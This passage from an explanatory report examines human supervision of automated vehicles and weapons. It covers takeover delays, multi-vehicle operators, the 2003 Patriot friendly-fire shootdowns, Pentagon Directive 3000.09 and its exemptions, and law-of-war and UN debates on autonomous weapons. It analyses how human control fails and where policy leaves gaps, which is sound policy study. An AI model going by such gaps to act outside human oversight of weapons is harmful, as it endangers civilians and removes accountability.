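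A calculation based on the average override time is too optimistic. If the average is 10 seconds, some overrides will take 12 or 15, and a one-second margin won't cover them. Designers need to know how long the slow responses take and how often nobody responds.

### How long people take

Researchers first studied these delays mainly with car drivers, often in simulators, where software drives until it prompts the person to take over. In research for its road safety report, the German vehicle-inspection company DEKRA (2024) found that four participants didn't try to take manual control. DEKRA called for more experimental trips on real roads and for research into why people take over poorly or not at all. In the fatal Uber test-car crash of 2018, the person who was supposed to take over was sitting in the driver's seat.

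One explanation, older than automated cars, is that the mind wanders when there is little to do. *Time Budget for Merchant Ship Control Takeover* (2025) traces this to the idea of "highway hypnosis" and notes that people are now widely thought to be poor supervisors of highly automated systems. Hawley adds that operators who rarely do a task by hand gradually get worse at it. They are then slower to notice a fault and less able to deal with it.

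Studies of vessels suggest longer delays than the ten seconds in the patrol example. *Foundation models on the bridge* (Christensen, Tufte and colleagues, 2025) cites early experiments on highly automated inland vessels in which takeovers could be expected to last more than 20 seconds, even in simplified scenarios. It also cites a survey about conventional merchant ships that put the time to respond and understand the situation, including the walk to the controls, on the order of minutes.

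Those takeover times would be far too long for the patrol vehicle, which covers 200 metres in 20 seconds. Ships often have more time. A vessel moving at 10 km/h travels only about 56 metres in 20 seconds, and the same survey put the time available in dangerous situations at several minutes, though this varied a lot. A ship also takes much longer to stop or turn than a small ground vehicle, which offsets some of this advantage. A takeover time therefore has to be compared with the time available.

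The draft international ship code called for navigation controls that a person could take over immediately. A joystick can meet that requirement even if the person using it needs 20 seconds to work out where the ship is going.

Christensen and colleagues built a system to look after a vessel during this gap. A fast monitor raises an alert when the camera shows something unusual. A vision-language model, which interprets pictures and answers in words, then either chooses a cautious path from several that other software has checked for open water or holds the vessel in position. The model can't change the overall voyage plan, and the operator can override it with a joystick at any time.

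The researchers tested the system on 40 harbour scenes. Models that responded in under ten seconds interpreted the scenes nearly as well as slower models. The system's choices matched people's judgements better than those made by simple rules based only on the shape of the open water, and it kept further from fires. In a trial on the water, the alert, the manoeuvre and the handover to an operator all worked in sequence.

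This is promising for slow vessels, but the system used only a camera and the trial involved one vessel. The model also uses up some of the available time choosing a manoeuvre. If that took ten seconds for the patrol vehicle, the model would be no faster than the operator.

Better displays could shorten the operator's delay. Tener and Lanir point out that remote operators usually join a vehicle without knowing what led up to the problem. Their mock-up therefore shows road signs from earlier on the route and warnings about what lies ahead. It also shows at all times whether the vehicle, a remote assistant or a remote driver has control. Their study didn't measure how much time these features save.

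### One operator, several vehicles

Remote operation doesn't necessarily save staff. According to Schroer, each Predator or Reaper needed two people in its ground station, a pilot and a sensor operator. The hope is that automation will let one person look after many vehicles. *A Path to Understanding Autonomy in Defense Technology*, a column in The Cipher Brief, argues that moving from one operator per vehicle to one for many would free the commander to think about strategy. Shipping companies have a similar reason to want one operator for several ships.

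Christensen and colleagues knew of no published demonstration that one operator could reliably supervise several vessels in realistic conditions. They cite a controlled study from 2024 in which operators performed worse when they supervised three vessels than when they supervised one. Takeovers were also worse when operators had 20 seconds rather than 60, and a lack of decision support worsened them further.

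Suppose each patrol vehicle needs its operator for one minute, six times an hour, and so takes up a tenth of the operator's attention. The table shows the chance that, when one vehicle has an emergency, at least one of the others already needs help. The chances are calculated as if the vehicles' needs were independent and there were no backlog.

| Vehicles per operator | Chance that another vehicle needs the operator |
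|---|---|
| 1 | 0% |
| 2 | 10% |
| 3 | 19% |
| 5 | 34% |
| 10 | 61% |

With ten vehicles, the requests would fill the entire hour and the operator would never catch up. Even five vehicles are too many for one operator to protect the man on the track reliably. The operator has only one second to spare in that case, so about one override in three would probably come too late, unless the operator could immediately stop handling the other vehicle.

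Operators can shorten the wait for help by sharing vehicles. Tener and Lanir describe a centre that queues requests by urgency and matches each with a suitable operator. If three operators shared 15 vehicles, the chance that three or more of the other vehicles already needed help would be about 16 per cent, less than half the figure for one operator with five vehicles. But the operator who took the call would be less likely to have been watching that vehicle, and might need longer to understand its situation.

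*Towards Efficient Certification of Maritime Remote Operation Centers* (2025) describes modes of remote operation that range from monitoring and instructing a whole fleet to controlling one ship directly. An operator who overrides one ship by taking direct control has little attention left to supervise the others.

The independence assumption is the weakest part of the calculation. Schroer warned in 2016 that a single thunderstorm could disable a large share of the US Air Force's surveillance and combat aircraft, because so many depended on the same few ground stations and satellites. Jamming or a software fault could likewise affect all five patrol vehicles at once, so a ratio that works on an ordinary night may fail when they all need help together.

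### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot missiles destroyed two allied aircraft and killed three people. In both incidents, people had a chance to prevent the shot. Patriot batteries are one of the best-documented cases of people supervising automation that can kill, although they don't patrol by themselves.

Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, an older system designed to shoot down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where friendly aircraft fly and misidentification is much more likely. Hawley recounts that when the Army introduced Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use the automatic mode. But in the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq fired Scud ballistic missiles, which arrived too fast for people to manage each step, and crews switched to automatic. The Army was delighted with the results and then reduced its crews'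 training and experience, although Hawley had warned in an unpublished 1992 paper against relying on the automatic mode.

#### The Tornado

Shortly before 3 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission. A Patriot crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. Its screen showed the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars, heading straight for the battery. The Patriot sent an electronic "friend or foe" query, which allied aircraft answer automatically, but got no reply. The crew fired, instantly killing the Tornado's pilot and navigator.

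The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry, which found a long list of contributory factors:

- The Patriot's computer recognised anti-radiation missiles by broad criteria that covered many types from around the world, when the criteria should have fitted the known Iraqi threat. The descending Tornado met them.
- The Tornado's reply system had a fault, probably a power failure, that the cockpit instruments didn't show. There was a procedure for returning with a broken system, but the crew had to know it was broken.
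- The battery hadn't loaded the codes for a second, unencrypted query that all coalition aircraft used.
- The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew depended on a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and had a poor picture of the surrounding airspace.
- The Army had trained the crew to react quickly, fire early and trust the system, with little practice at spotting false alarms.

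US Central Command, which ran the war, also investigated and found that the crew had followed its rules and had not been negligent, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). Nobody faced charges or discipline.

The Ministry of Defence says the crew had about one minute, but *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), a review of the Army's efforts to fit the system to its operators, gives less than ten seconds. The two estimates may start from different points. Ten seconds would hardly have given the crew time to question the computer. A minute would have been long enough, but the crew had no obvious reason to question it, because everything on the screen pointed to a missile. The British inquiry concluded that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its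 flight path changed.

#### The F/A-18

After the Tornado was shot down, commanders had batteries keep their launchers on standby. The system could stay in automatic mode but couldn't fire until somebody returned a launcher to "ready". This was supposed to give people time to check the target again.

On 2 April, two US Navy F/A-18s were returning to their aircraft carrier from central Iraq. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports Central Command's findings. One Patriot battery mistook a jet for an Iraqi missile and told its command centre, which made the same mistake. A second battery, closer to the front, then detected the jet and concluded that a missile was heading for the battery. With each report, the operators became more confident that they were all seeing the same missile. The command centre ordered a launch, which killed the pilot,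 Lieutenant Nathan White.

Hawley gives a different account in *Patriot Wars*. He attributes the false missile track to radar interference and writes that the officer in charge at the command centre ordered "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired. With no Iraqi missile to hit, the interceptor searched with its own seeker and found the F/A-18.

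If Hawley is right, the safeguard failed because keeping the launchers on standby had made "ready" the final approval to fire, and the officer who gave it either didn't know this or forgot it under pressure. The agreement between the stations was also weaker evidence than it seemed if the same interference had affected both batteries, or if each report made the next operator expect a missile.

An Army board later recommended reprimanding the officer for failing to abort the missile after launch. Hawley considers this unfair and a case of hindsight. To abort it, the officer would have had to realise, while the missile was in the air, that an order to prepare had caused a launch and that the target was false. Central Command decided against any discipline. Its investigation did find that soldiers had violated standard launch procedures, according to NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before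 shootdown*, but the published summary didn't explain how.

#### Why supervision failed

The crews had working controls and the authority to hold fire, but they lacked a reason to doubt the computer. Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air-defence centre, asked Hawley's laboratory how to keep crews alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". He also worried about their "absolute trust in automation".

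That trust came from the crews' superiors. The Army's investigators criticised training that drilled crews in routines instead of judgement, and thought the weapon too lethal for crews with such limited training. A July 2003 briefing, quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), acknowledged that officers had spent 12 years concentrating on ballistic missiles and had lost some of their skill at tracking everything else in the sky. Developers knew from earlier tests that Patriot sometimes misclassified objects, but Hawley found that the crews' training hadn't covered this.

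The figures also show why blind trust was a poor policy. American Patriots engaged nine ballistic missiles and two allied aircraft in the war, so 18 per cent of their engagements were mistakes. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, and the Patriots shot down an aircraft on only about one in 20,000. Mistakes still made up a large share of the engagements because real threats were so rare, as with the false alarms at the fence. The Defense Science Board (2005) concluded that a largely automatic system designed for heavy missile attacks was a poor match for a sky with some 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile.

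The board judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success, with at least eight of the nine ballistic missiles stopped and no damage from any of them. Misidentification also happened in the other direction, when an American pilot mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy missile site and fired on it, though nobody was hurt.

#### What changed

The quickest and crudest change came after the second shootdown, when the Air Force, which controlled Patriot operations, barred the batteries from firing without its specific authorisation, even in self-defence. Getting authorisation would often take too long against a ballistic missile, so the decision more or less took Patriot out of the war. Luckily, Iraq fired no more missiles that needed stopping. As of 2017, the Air Force still held the authority to fire.

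Other changes dealt with the causes. By December 2004 the Army had added satellite radios connecting battalion command centres to higher headquarters and improved the software that identified aircraft, according to the U.S. Army's *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom*. The British recommended testing each aircraft's reply system after take-off and fitting a cockpit warning for every way that system could fail. The Defense Science Board wanted the encrypted query system, which had already performed poorly in exercises, to be properly repaired. It also wanted safe corridors for returning aircraft and more control for Patriot's operators.

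The Army also tested a larger command post to replace the van from which two people ran an engagement. It trained crews on incidents like those of 2003 and taught them to question the computer's classifications. But Hawley reported in 2007 that mistaken shootdowns of friendly aircraft were still far too common in tests of the new software. Ten years later, he wrote that similar errors still occurred, especially when a test departed from its script. Training had not become much longer, and soldiers still moved on before they had mastered the job.

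The problem is still current. In autumn 2026, as the Pentagon planned a new command for autonomous warfare, Tucker (2026) argued in *The Pentagon’s autonomy command should draw on lessons old and new* that the command should learn from earlier systems.

### Who should have the last word

The usual case for always letting a person overrule the machine goes roughly like this:

1. Software will meet situations its designers didn't foresee.
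2. A person can sometimes recognise these when the software can't.
3. So a person should always have the last word.

The first two steps seem right. Hawley calls automation "brittle" because it copes badly with ambiguous cases, and a man who looks like dry grass is an ambiguous case. But the conclusion follows only if people's corrections do more good than their mistakes do harm.

Suppose the software makes 10,000 decisions, 10 of which would each cause an accident. The operator prevents 6 of these accidents but also steps in needlessly in 1 per cent of the other cases, or about 100 times. If more than 6 of those needless interventions cause accidents, the vehicle would be safer without the override.

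The patrol vehicle's stop button easily passes this test, since a needless stop on an empty track wastes a minute. Sudden steering may fail it, because an operator working from a delayed picture could easily steer the vehicle into a ditch. A fighter pilot's stick movements during an automatic recovery from a dive may also fail it.

Deciding how much control to give people is harder with weapons, because holding fire can also kill. Hawley supports a high degree of automation against a mass missile attack, because operators who insisted on checking every shot could let missiles through. The Air Force's restriction after the F/A-18 shootdown put people in charge, and would have been dangerous if Iraq had kept firing. The same caution would have saved three lives when the target was a single unidentified aircraft in a sky full of allies. The right amount of human control depended on what was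 in the sky that day, which is a good reason to let commanders change it rather than fix it permanently at either extreme.

Human override also depends on operators who can use it well. Hawley recommends crews who practise on difficult and misleading cases, stay in the job long enough to become good at it, and learn from experience when to trust the system, all of which is expensive. He argues that automation often increases the need for training, and that an automated system with a badly trained crew is in effect fully automatic. An army that wants to save money on operators probably can't rely on them to catch rare mistakes. It would do better to slow the vehicle down or give it a simpler job.

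## Armed vehicles and the decision to use force

If the army mounts a machine gun on the patrol vehicle's roof, the vehicle can still drive itself while a soldier in the control room aims and fires the gun. Alternatively, a soldier can drive while the gun finds and shoots at incoming drones by itself. Real weapons divide control in both ways. The Jaguar on the Gaza border drives itself around obstacles, but the Israeli military says its people keep full operational control. The Patriot batteries that shot down two allied aircraft in 2003 couldn't drive themselves, but in automatic mode they fired unless somebody stopped them.

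Policy on autonomous weapons deals with how a vehicle's weapon is controlled, not how the vehicle is steered. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) explains that an autonomous weapon selects and engages targets without human intervention. With a remotely operated drone, a person may do both. American policy excludes unarmed vehicles, even those that drive themselves, so it would not have covered the patrol vehicle before it was fitted with a gun.

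### The American definitions

The American rules are in Directive 3000.09, a Pentagon policy that dates from 2012. The current public version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), sorts weapons by who selects the target:

- A semi-autonomous weapon system is one "intended to only engage individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected.
- An autonomous weapon system, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator".
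- An operator-supervised autonomous weapon system is an autonomous weapon whose design lets operators step in and end an engagement before it does unacceptable damage.

A weapon that can operate autonomously still counts as autonomous rather than semi-autonomous when an operator supervises it and can stop it, although the stop button changes which rules apply to the weapon.

On its own, a semi-autonomous weapon can find, track and identify possible targets, point them out to the operator, rank the ones the operator has selected, time the shot and guide the missile. The Ukrainian drones that follow a marked target after losing their signal are semi-autonomous by this definition, although nobody can call them off in the last few seconds. A homing missile that finds its target only after launch can also qualify if the crew's tactics make it likely that the selected target is the only one it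 will detect. The same missile could therefore qualify over an empty sea but not in a crowded strait.

Who selects a target depends on how selection is defined. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), the first version of the directive, defined it as the determination that a target "is to be engaged". The 2023 version defines it as the identification of a target "for engagement". The older wording is clearer about where the decision lies. If software outlines one man in red and the operator presses the fire button a second later, the operator plainly determined that the gun should engage him, but it is less clear whether the operator or the software identified him.

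The operator can also select a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of enemy tanks. A type of target, such as a model of tank, is too general. At the border fence, an operator could select "those three men at the gap", but not "anyone with a rifle".

This distinction is harder to keep once the targets move. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* describes a hypothetical brigade that sends a swarm of drones against a tank formation scouts spotted 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks scatter before the drones arrive. It is uncertain whether the drones may then hunt for single tanks presumed to have belonged to the formation. The same problem arises for the gun if the three men at the fence run into an orchard full of fruit pickers. If the gun never lost sight of them, it would still be engaging the operator's targets, but if it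 lost them and searched the orchard for three similar men, it would in effect be selecting its own targets.

The definitions also overlap. A weapon is autonomous if it can select its own targets and semi-autonomous if it is intended for use only on targets an operator has selected, so some weapons are both. Just Security gives the example of the Altius, a drone made by the American company Anduril that can reportedly carry out a whole mission on its own. Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still makes the final decision to attack.

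When a weapon could fit both categories, the directive mostly classifies it by its intended use. Semi-autonomous weapons avoid the strictest review if they have no mode "in which they are intended to function as an autonomous weapon system". This is practical because almost any weapon with a good enough tracker could be made to choose targets. But a software setting or a standing order may then be all that keeps a weapon exempt from that review. The directive therefore requires commanders to get new approval before using or modifying a weapon in a way that takes it outside the exemptions.

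### Appropriate human judgment

The directive's central requirement is that every autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't require a person to approve each shot. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quotes a Pentagon official who said in 2026 that, under the directive, a human operator "has always been in the loop". That may describe what the military does, but the directive doesn't require it, and its definition of an autonomous weapon would make little sense if it did.

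The directive also does not define "appropriate". According to Just Security, the US mission to the United Nations explained in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right level varies with the situation. This argument has some merit, as the case for automating Patriot against mass missile attacks showed. But without a definition, nobody can show that a particular weapon fails the test.

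The requirements around this phrase are more definite. Testing must be realistic and include an enemy who adapts. The weapon must complete its engagements within the time and area the commander intended, or else stop or request operator input. On the patrol vehicle, for example, the gun might work only between two marked fence posts and only until six in the morning. The weapon's controls must make clear to trained operators what they have to do and what the system will do, and there must be clear procedures for switching functions on and off.

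Most autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development begins, and again before troops receive them. The Under Secretary of Defense for Policy and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The under secretary for research joins them for the first, and the under secretary for acquisition for the second. They check, among other things, that the design accounts for risks to people and objects that aren't targets, that the military can quickly reprogram the weapon if it behaves in unintended ways, and that lawyers have reviewed it. A substantial change to the software, the targets or the place of use requires another review.

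It is hard to know how strict these reviews are in practice. The Pentagon wouldn't comment when DefenseScoop asked about particular weapons for *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023).

In cases of urgent military need, the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the review. The 2012 text did not allow the legal review to be waived, but the 2023 text drops that exception. The change probably matters less than it seems, because a separate paragraph, which the waiver doesn't cover, still requires the military services to conduct legal reviews of these weapons. ETO AGORA, a database of AI legislation, summarises a provision requiring the Pentagon to tell Congress of any waiver within 30 days and give its reason and expected duration.

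### The exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles

Four kinds of weapon are exempt from senior review. The 2012 and 2023 texts treat them differently.

| Weapon | 2012 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous weapon | Exempt. On an unmanned platform, it must not start choosing targets if communications fail | Exempt if it has no autonomous mode. No separate rule on lost communications |
| Supervised weapon defending a crewed vehicle or a base with people | Exempt against "time-critical or saturation attacks". May not select humans as targets | Exempt against the same attacks. May select only materiel, meaning equipment |
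| Supervised weapon defending an uncrewed vehicle | Needs senior review | Exempt if it selects only materiel. The attack need not be time-critical or a saturation attack |
| Non-lethal, non-kinetic weapon, such as a jammer, used on materiel | Exempt | Exempt |

The third row matters most for optionally piloted vehicles. In 2012, an autonomous gun was exempt from senior review only if it was protecting people. The 2023 text extends the exemption to guns that defend "operationally deployed remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles and/or vessels". A gun that protects a crew is exempt only if it is there for local defence against attacks that are too fast or too numerous to handle one by one, but this condition doesn't apply to a gun that protects an empty vehicle.

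This is odd, because the looser rule applies where there are fewer lives to save. The condition is stated for crewed vehicles but not for empty ones, both in the policy and in the flow chart that officials use to decide whether a weapon needs review. A lawyer would therefore have good grounds for relying on the difference. The drafters may have left the condition out because an empty vehicle has nobody aboard to shoot back, or because they thought "defending" already implies an attack under way.

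Suppose a slow reconnaissance drone hovers near the patrol vehicle. If a soldier is aboard, an autonomous gun meant for such targets would probably not fit the exemption for crewed vehicles, since one slow drone is neither a saturation attack nor a very urgent threat. If no one is aboard, the gun may well be exempt, provided shooting down the drone counts as defending the vehicle. If a soldier rides along while software drives, the vehicle arguably both has personnel aboard and is autonomous, and the directive doesn't specify which exemption applies.

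Limiting targets to "materiel" also does not rule out deaths. A motorboat is materiel, and the people in it may die when it sinks. Neither exemption for supervised weapons requires the target to be unoccupied.

The exemption for empty vehicles requires supervision, which depends on a working link. If an enemy jams the link, the operator can no longer stop the gun. The 2012 rule on lost communications covered only semi-autonomous weapons, so it wouldn't have helped directly. But in 2012 a supervised gun on an empty vehicle would have gone to senior review, where somebody could have asked about jamming. The directive now imposes only a general duty to make failures rare and limit their consequences, and it lists jamming and degraded communications among the causes of failure. Making the gun stop firing when the link fails would meet that duty well enough, but the directive doesn't explicitly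 require this.

A weapon exempt from senior review is still subject to testing, legal review and the requirement of human judgment, and officials are supposed to document why it is exempt.

### Four guns on one vehicle

The table applies the 2023 definitions to four versions of the armed patrol vehicle.

| Version | Who drives | How the gun works | Class | Senior review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator's gun | Software | Software finds and tracks people. The operator picks one and orders the shot | Semi-autonomous | No |
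| Anti-drone gun | A soldier in the control room | The gun selects and shoots at drones attacking the vehicle. An operator can stop it | Operator-supervised autonomous | No |
| Fence gun | Software | The gun warns anyone within 15 metres and fires after 20 seconds unless the operator stops it | Operator-supervised autonomous | Yes, because it targets people |
| Switchable gun | Software | Like the operator's gun, but it selects its own targets if the link fails | Autonomous | Yes |

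An official can't determine which form to fill in for a weapon from who drives the vehicle. The vehicle with the operator-controlled gun drives itself all night, yet it is the least autonomous weapon of the four. The anti-drone gun is an autonomous weapon even though a person drives the vehicle that carries it.

If the operator does nothing, the fence gun fires but the operator's gun does not. Changing one setting from "approve" to "veto" would therefore move a weapon from the least restricted category to one that needs six signatures. A weapon would still meet the definition of semi-autonomous even if the operator approved by reflex.

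Whether the fence gun counts as "supervised" depends on its 20-second wait before firing. An operator who took 10 to 15 seconds to step in, as in the earlier example, would have 5 to 10 seconds to spare. If the designers cut the wait to three seconds, the operator couldn't prevent the first shot, and it would be hard to argue that anyone could end the engagement before it caused unacceptable damage.

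The switchable gun needs senior review even if its link never fails, because the directive covers weapons with both kinds of mode. The army could avoid the review by removing the autonomous mode, but not by promising to leave it off.

All four versions place the important choices on or near the vehicle, but those choices may be made elsewhere. Software at a distant headquarters could combine reports from many sensors, rank the possible targets and send one to the operator, who has half a minute to accept it. The gun would still be semi-autonomous. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, argues that this software should count as a weapon system in its own right, because it selects targets and decides when to strike. The proposal would address a real gap, but it would also bring a lot of ordinary planning software under weapons rules unless somebody found a good way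 to distinguish software that advises from software that selects targets.

### After the June 2026 memorandum

On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which contains the order, also calls for a yearly review of the directive.

No updated directive was public by early December 2026. It is unclear whether the Pentagon missed the deadline or finished a text without releasing it. The latest public version is from 2023, so outsiders cannot tell what has changed, if anything.

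The memorandum gives some indication of what the President wants. It is mainly about adopting AI faster, and it criticizes earlier governments for "undue bureaucracy". It calls for AI systems that "respect the chain of command and operational authorities" and makes commanders at every level responsible. It also requires systems to be controllable, meaning that people can monitor them and take corrective action as needed. A supervised weapon could easily meet that definition, which doesn't require anyone to approve a target first.

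One passage covers companies, which the directive hardly considers. No company may have the ability to disable an AI system that troops depend on, or to change it materially without the government's knowledge and approval. If a contractor supplied the patrol vehicle's recognition software and later found it mistook hoes for rifles, the contractor could warn the army but couldn't switch the software off. The background is a dispute with the AI company Anthropic. AP reported that Anthropic wanted a contractual assurance that the military wouldn't use its technology in fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth insisted that the military be free to use it for any purpose the Pentagon considered lawful.

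According to NOTUS, the Senate's draft of the annual defence bill would prohibit the use of AI to plan attacks without "appropriate levels of human judgment" and would write some of the directive's testing rules into law. The draft uses the directive's phrase without defining it. Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 revision at the Pentagon, told NOTUS that he wasn't very worried about the update but that it would be useful for Congress to guarantee the human role in law.

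Some evidence suggests that practice differs from written policy. In October, the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, published a survey of officials working on ten military AI projects. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that four of the ten said their project's requirements weren't aligned with the Pentagon's principles for responsible AI. Three didn't know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously once it was in use. The directive requires a monitoring plan before troops receive an autonomous weapon that has gone through senior review. The uncertainty about monitoring is worrying, even though the survey covered only ten of more than 300 projects, some of them at an early stage and not all of them weapons.

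The 2023 directive also makes the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff responsible for publishing joint doctrine, the common guidance on how the services fight. No 2026 joint doctrine on human control of these weapons was public by early December.

The planned Autonomous Warfare Command hasn't filled the gap. Hegseth announced it on 30 September as a four-star command that would build and supply robotic systems for all the services. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a one-page memo of 30 November that sets dates for choosing a commander and starting operations by October 2027. The mission statement is about building affordable unmanned systems quickly and "winning the cost exchange", and doesn't mention human control. The omission may mean little, since a one-page schedule wouldn't normally discuss human judgment,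 and the directive would bind the command in any case. The command may also never start operating, because Congress has to authorise it, and Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* reports that support there is uncertain.

### The law of war and the preset gun

A weapon that complies with the directive can still be illegal to use. In an armed conflict, attackers must distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions to protect them. Only people can have legal duties, so the officer who approves the fence gun's rule has to fulfill most of these in advance.

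These are wartime rules. Along a peaceful border, the much stricter rules for police would apply, and shooting a smuggler for standing too close to a vehicle would be a crime.

#### Distinction

Attackers may aim at combatants and at civilians taking a direct part in the fighting, but not at other civilians or at soldiers who are surrendering or too badly wounded to fight. The fence gun's rule is based on distance, but being within 15 metres of a vehicle is weak evidence of hostility, because a wounded man might come that close to get help.

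Adding the detection software from the earlier example wouldn't make the rule acceptable, because a gun that fired whenever the software raised an alarm would shoot at about ten harmless people or animals for every attacker. No treaty sets a permitted error rate, but an officer who approved the rule knowing this could hardly claim to be distinguishing attackers from harmless people.

Identifying targets is much easier for the anti-drone gun. It fires at objects in the air, so it is unlikely to mistake a farm worker for a target, and a fast object heading straight for the vehicle is likely to be an attack. The main risk is shooting down friendly aircraft, as Patriot crews did in 2003.

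Where a preset weapon is used matters as much as which weapon it is. If the fence ran through a cleared minefield that no civilian had entered for years, distance would be far better evidence. This is a reasonable argument for allowing some preset weapons in some places, and for requiring the officer who approves one to state exactly where it may be used.

#### Proportionality

An attack is unlawful if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage. That comparison depends on what is around the target at the time of the attack, which people who approve a rule days earlier can't know.

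Suppose an anti-drone gun's bullets land in a field 800 metres behind the fence. At two in the morning the field is empty, and shooting down a cheap drone may be worth the small risk. During the harvest 30 people are in the field, so the expected harm is much greater, although the drone is worth no more than before. The gun's software detects only the drone, so it responds the same way in both cases.

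An officer can reduce the risk to farmers by limiting when the gun can fire and in which directions. This is more reliable than using software to determine whether stopping a drone justifies endangering a farmer. The directive's limits on time and area serve the same purpose. These limits don't protect farmers if the harvest comes early and nobody tells the officer.

#### Precautions

Attackers must do what is feasible to verify the target, choose methods that spare civilians, and give effective warning when circumstances permit. They must also cancel an attack if it becomes clear that the target is a civilian. The fence gun gives a warning, but a deaf person wouldn't hear it and someone who doesn't know the language might not understand it.

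The duty to cancel an attack is the hardest one to preset, because somebody has to notice that the man is a farmer while there is still time to stop the gun. The operator can do this during the 20-second wait. If the link fails, nobody can, and the attack will be stopped only if the gun is designed to stop when the link is lost. The switchable gun's design is backwards, because it starts choosing targets when the last person who could cancel an attack has lost contact with it.

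The equipment also affects what is feasible. An army that could easily have sent the operator a picture before firing will find it hard to argue that checking was impossible.

#### Weapons review

The 1977 Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires countries that have joined it to conduct a legal review of a new weapon before their militaries buy or modify it. The United States hasn't joined, but its own policies require legal reviews, and the directive applies them to autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons in particular.

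A machine gun alone would easily pass a legal review. The combination of the gun, the recognition software and the rule for firing is harder to assess, because parts that are lawful on their own can form a weapon that its users can't aim lawfully. Software updates make the review an ongoing job, since an update that lets the system recognise a new kind of drone may also change how it responds to birds, kites or a man holding a ladder.

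The Pentagon wants faster legal reviews of counter-drone weapons. In a memo of 28 September 2026, Hegseth called for them to be done within ten days of receiving the necessary information, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. Ten days may be plenty for a familiar gun and aiming system. For a learned classifier, the lawyers would have to rely heavily on test results, so much would depend on whether the "necessary information" included tests in fog, at harvest time and with friendly drones overhead. The memo doesn't change the rules on when troops may fire.

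#### Command responsibility

The directive requires the people who authorise, direct or operate these weapons to use appropriate care and follow the law of war. A Pentagon official told NOTUS that responsibility for an AI tool rests with the operator and the chain of command, not with the software.

The legal doctrine of command responsibility holds commanders liable for crimes by their subordinates that they knew or should have known about and didn't prevent or punish. It fits armed vehicles awkwardly because a vehicle isn't a subordinate and can't commit a crime. If a vehicle patrolling a fence responds to a false alarm and kills a farmer, it is more natural to treat the officer who deployed it as an attacker and ask what the officer knew. An officer who knew how often the alarms were false is at serious risk of criminal liability, while one who didn't may have made an honest mistake, which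 is normally not a war crime.

The doctrine is useful again when applied to the officer's superior. A superior who learns that the gun has shot three farmers and still leaves it switched on has failed to control a human subordinate, which is the kind of failure the doctrine was made for.

### The UN talks

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons at the United Nations in Geneva for more than a decade. They meet under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Almost all of them agree that the existing law of war applies to autonomous weapons, but they disagree about whether it is enough.

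The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, thinks existing law isn't enough. It wants a binding treaty that would ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or target people directly, and restrict the rest. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots wants similar rules, including a ban on weapons that people can't meaningfully control. Either plan would prohibit the fence gun. Both would probably allow the anti-drone gun with limits on its use, and neither would restrict the operator's gun.

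The main argument for new rules is that the person who switches on an autonomous weapon may not know what it will strike, or when, or where. The duties of distinction, proportionality and precaution all depend on somebody knowing roughly what is about to happen. If that is right, an army could follow every existing rule in good faith without anyone having made the judgment the rules require.

The United States and Russia are among the countries that oppose a binding treaty and think existing law is sufficient. Their best argument is that the law already forbids attacks that can't distinguish between military targets and civilians, so a really unpredictable weapon is already illegal, while a broad ban might take away defensive guns that save lives. This argument works well for the anti-drone gun. It is less convincing for the fence gun, because a court would establish that the gun was illegal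 only years after the shooting, whereas a ban would stop an army from building it.

An expert group, the GGE on LAWS, spent three years on a text that might bridge the gap. Its December 2025 draft, *Rolling text* (2025), described a lethal autonomous weapon as one that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention. The Pentagon's definition includes only selecting and engaging. If a weapon must do all three, a government could argue that a gun programmed with pictures of enemy vehicles falls outside the definition, because people had already identified the targets. Diplomats have to plan for this argument even though it is weak.

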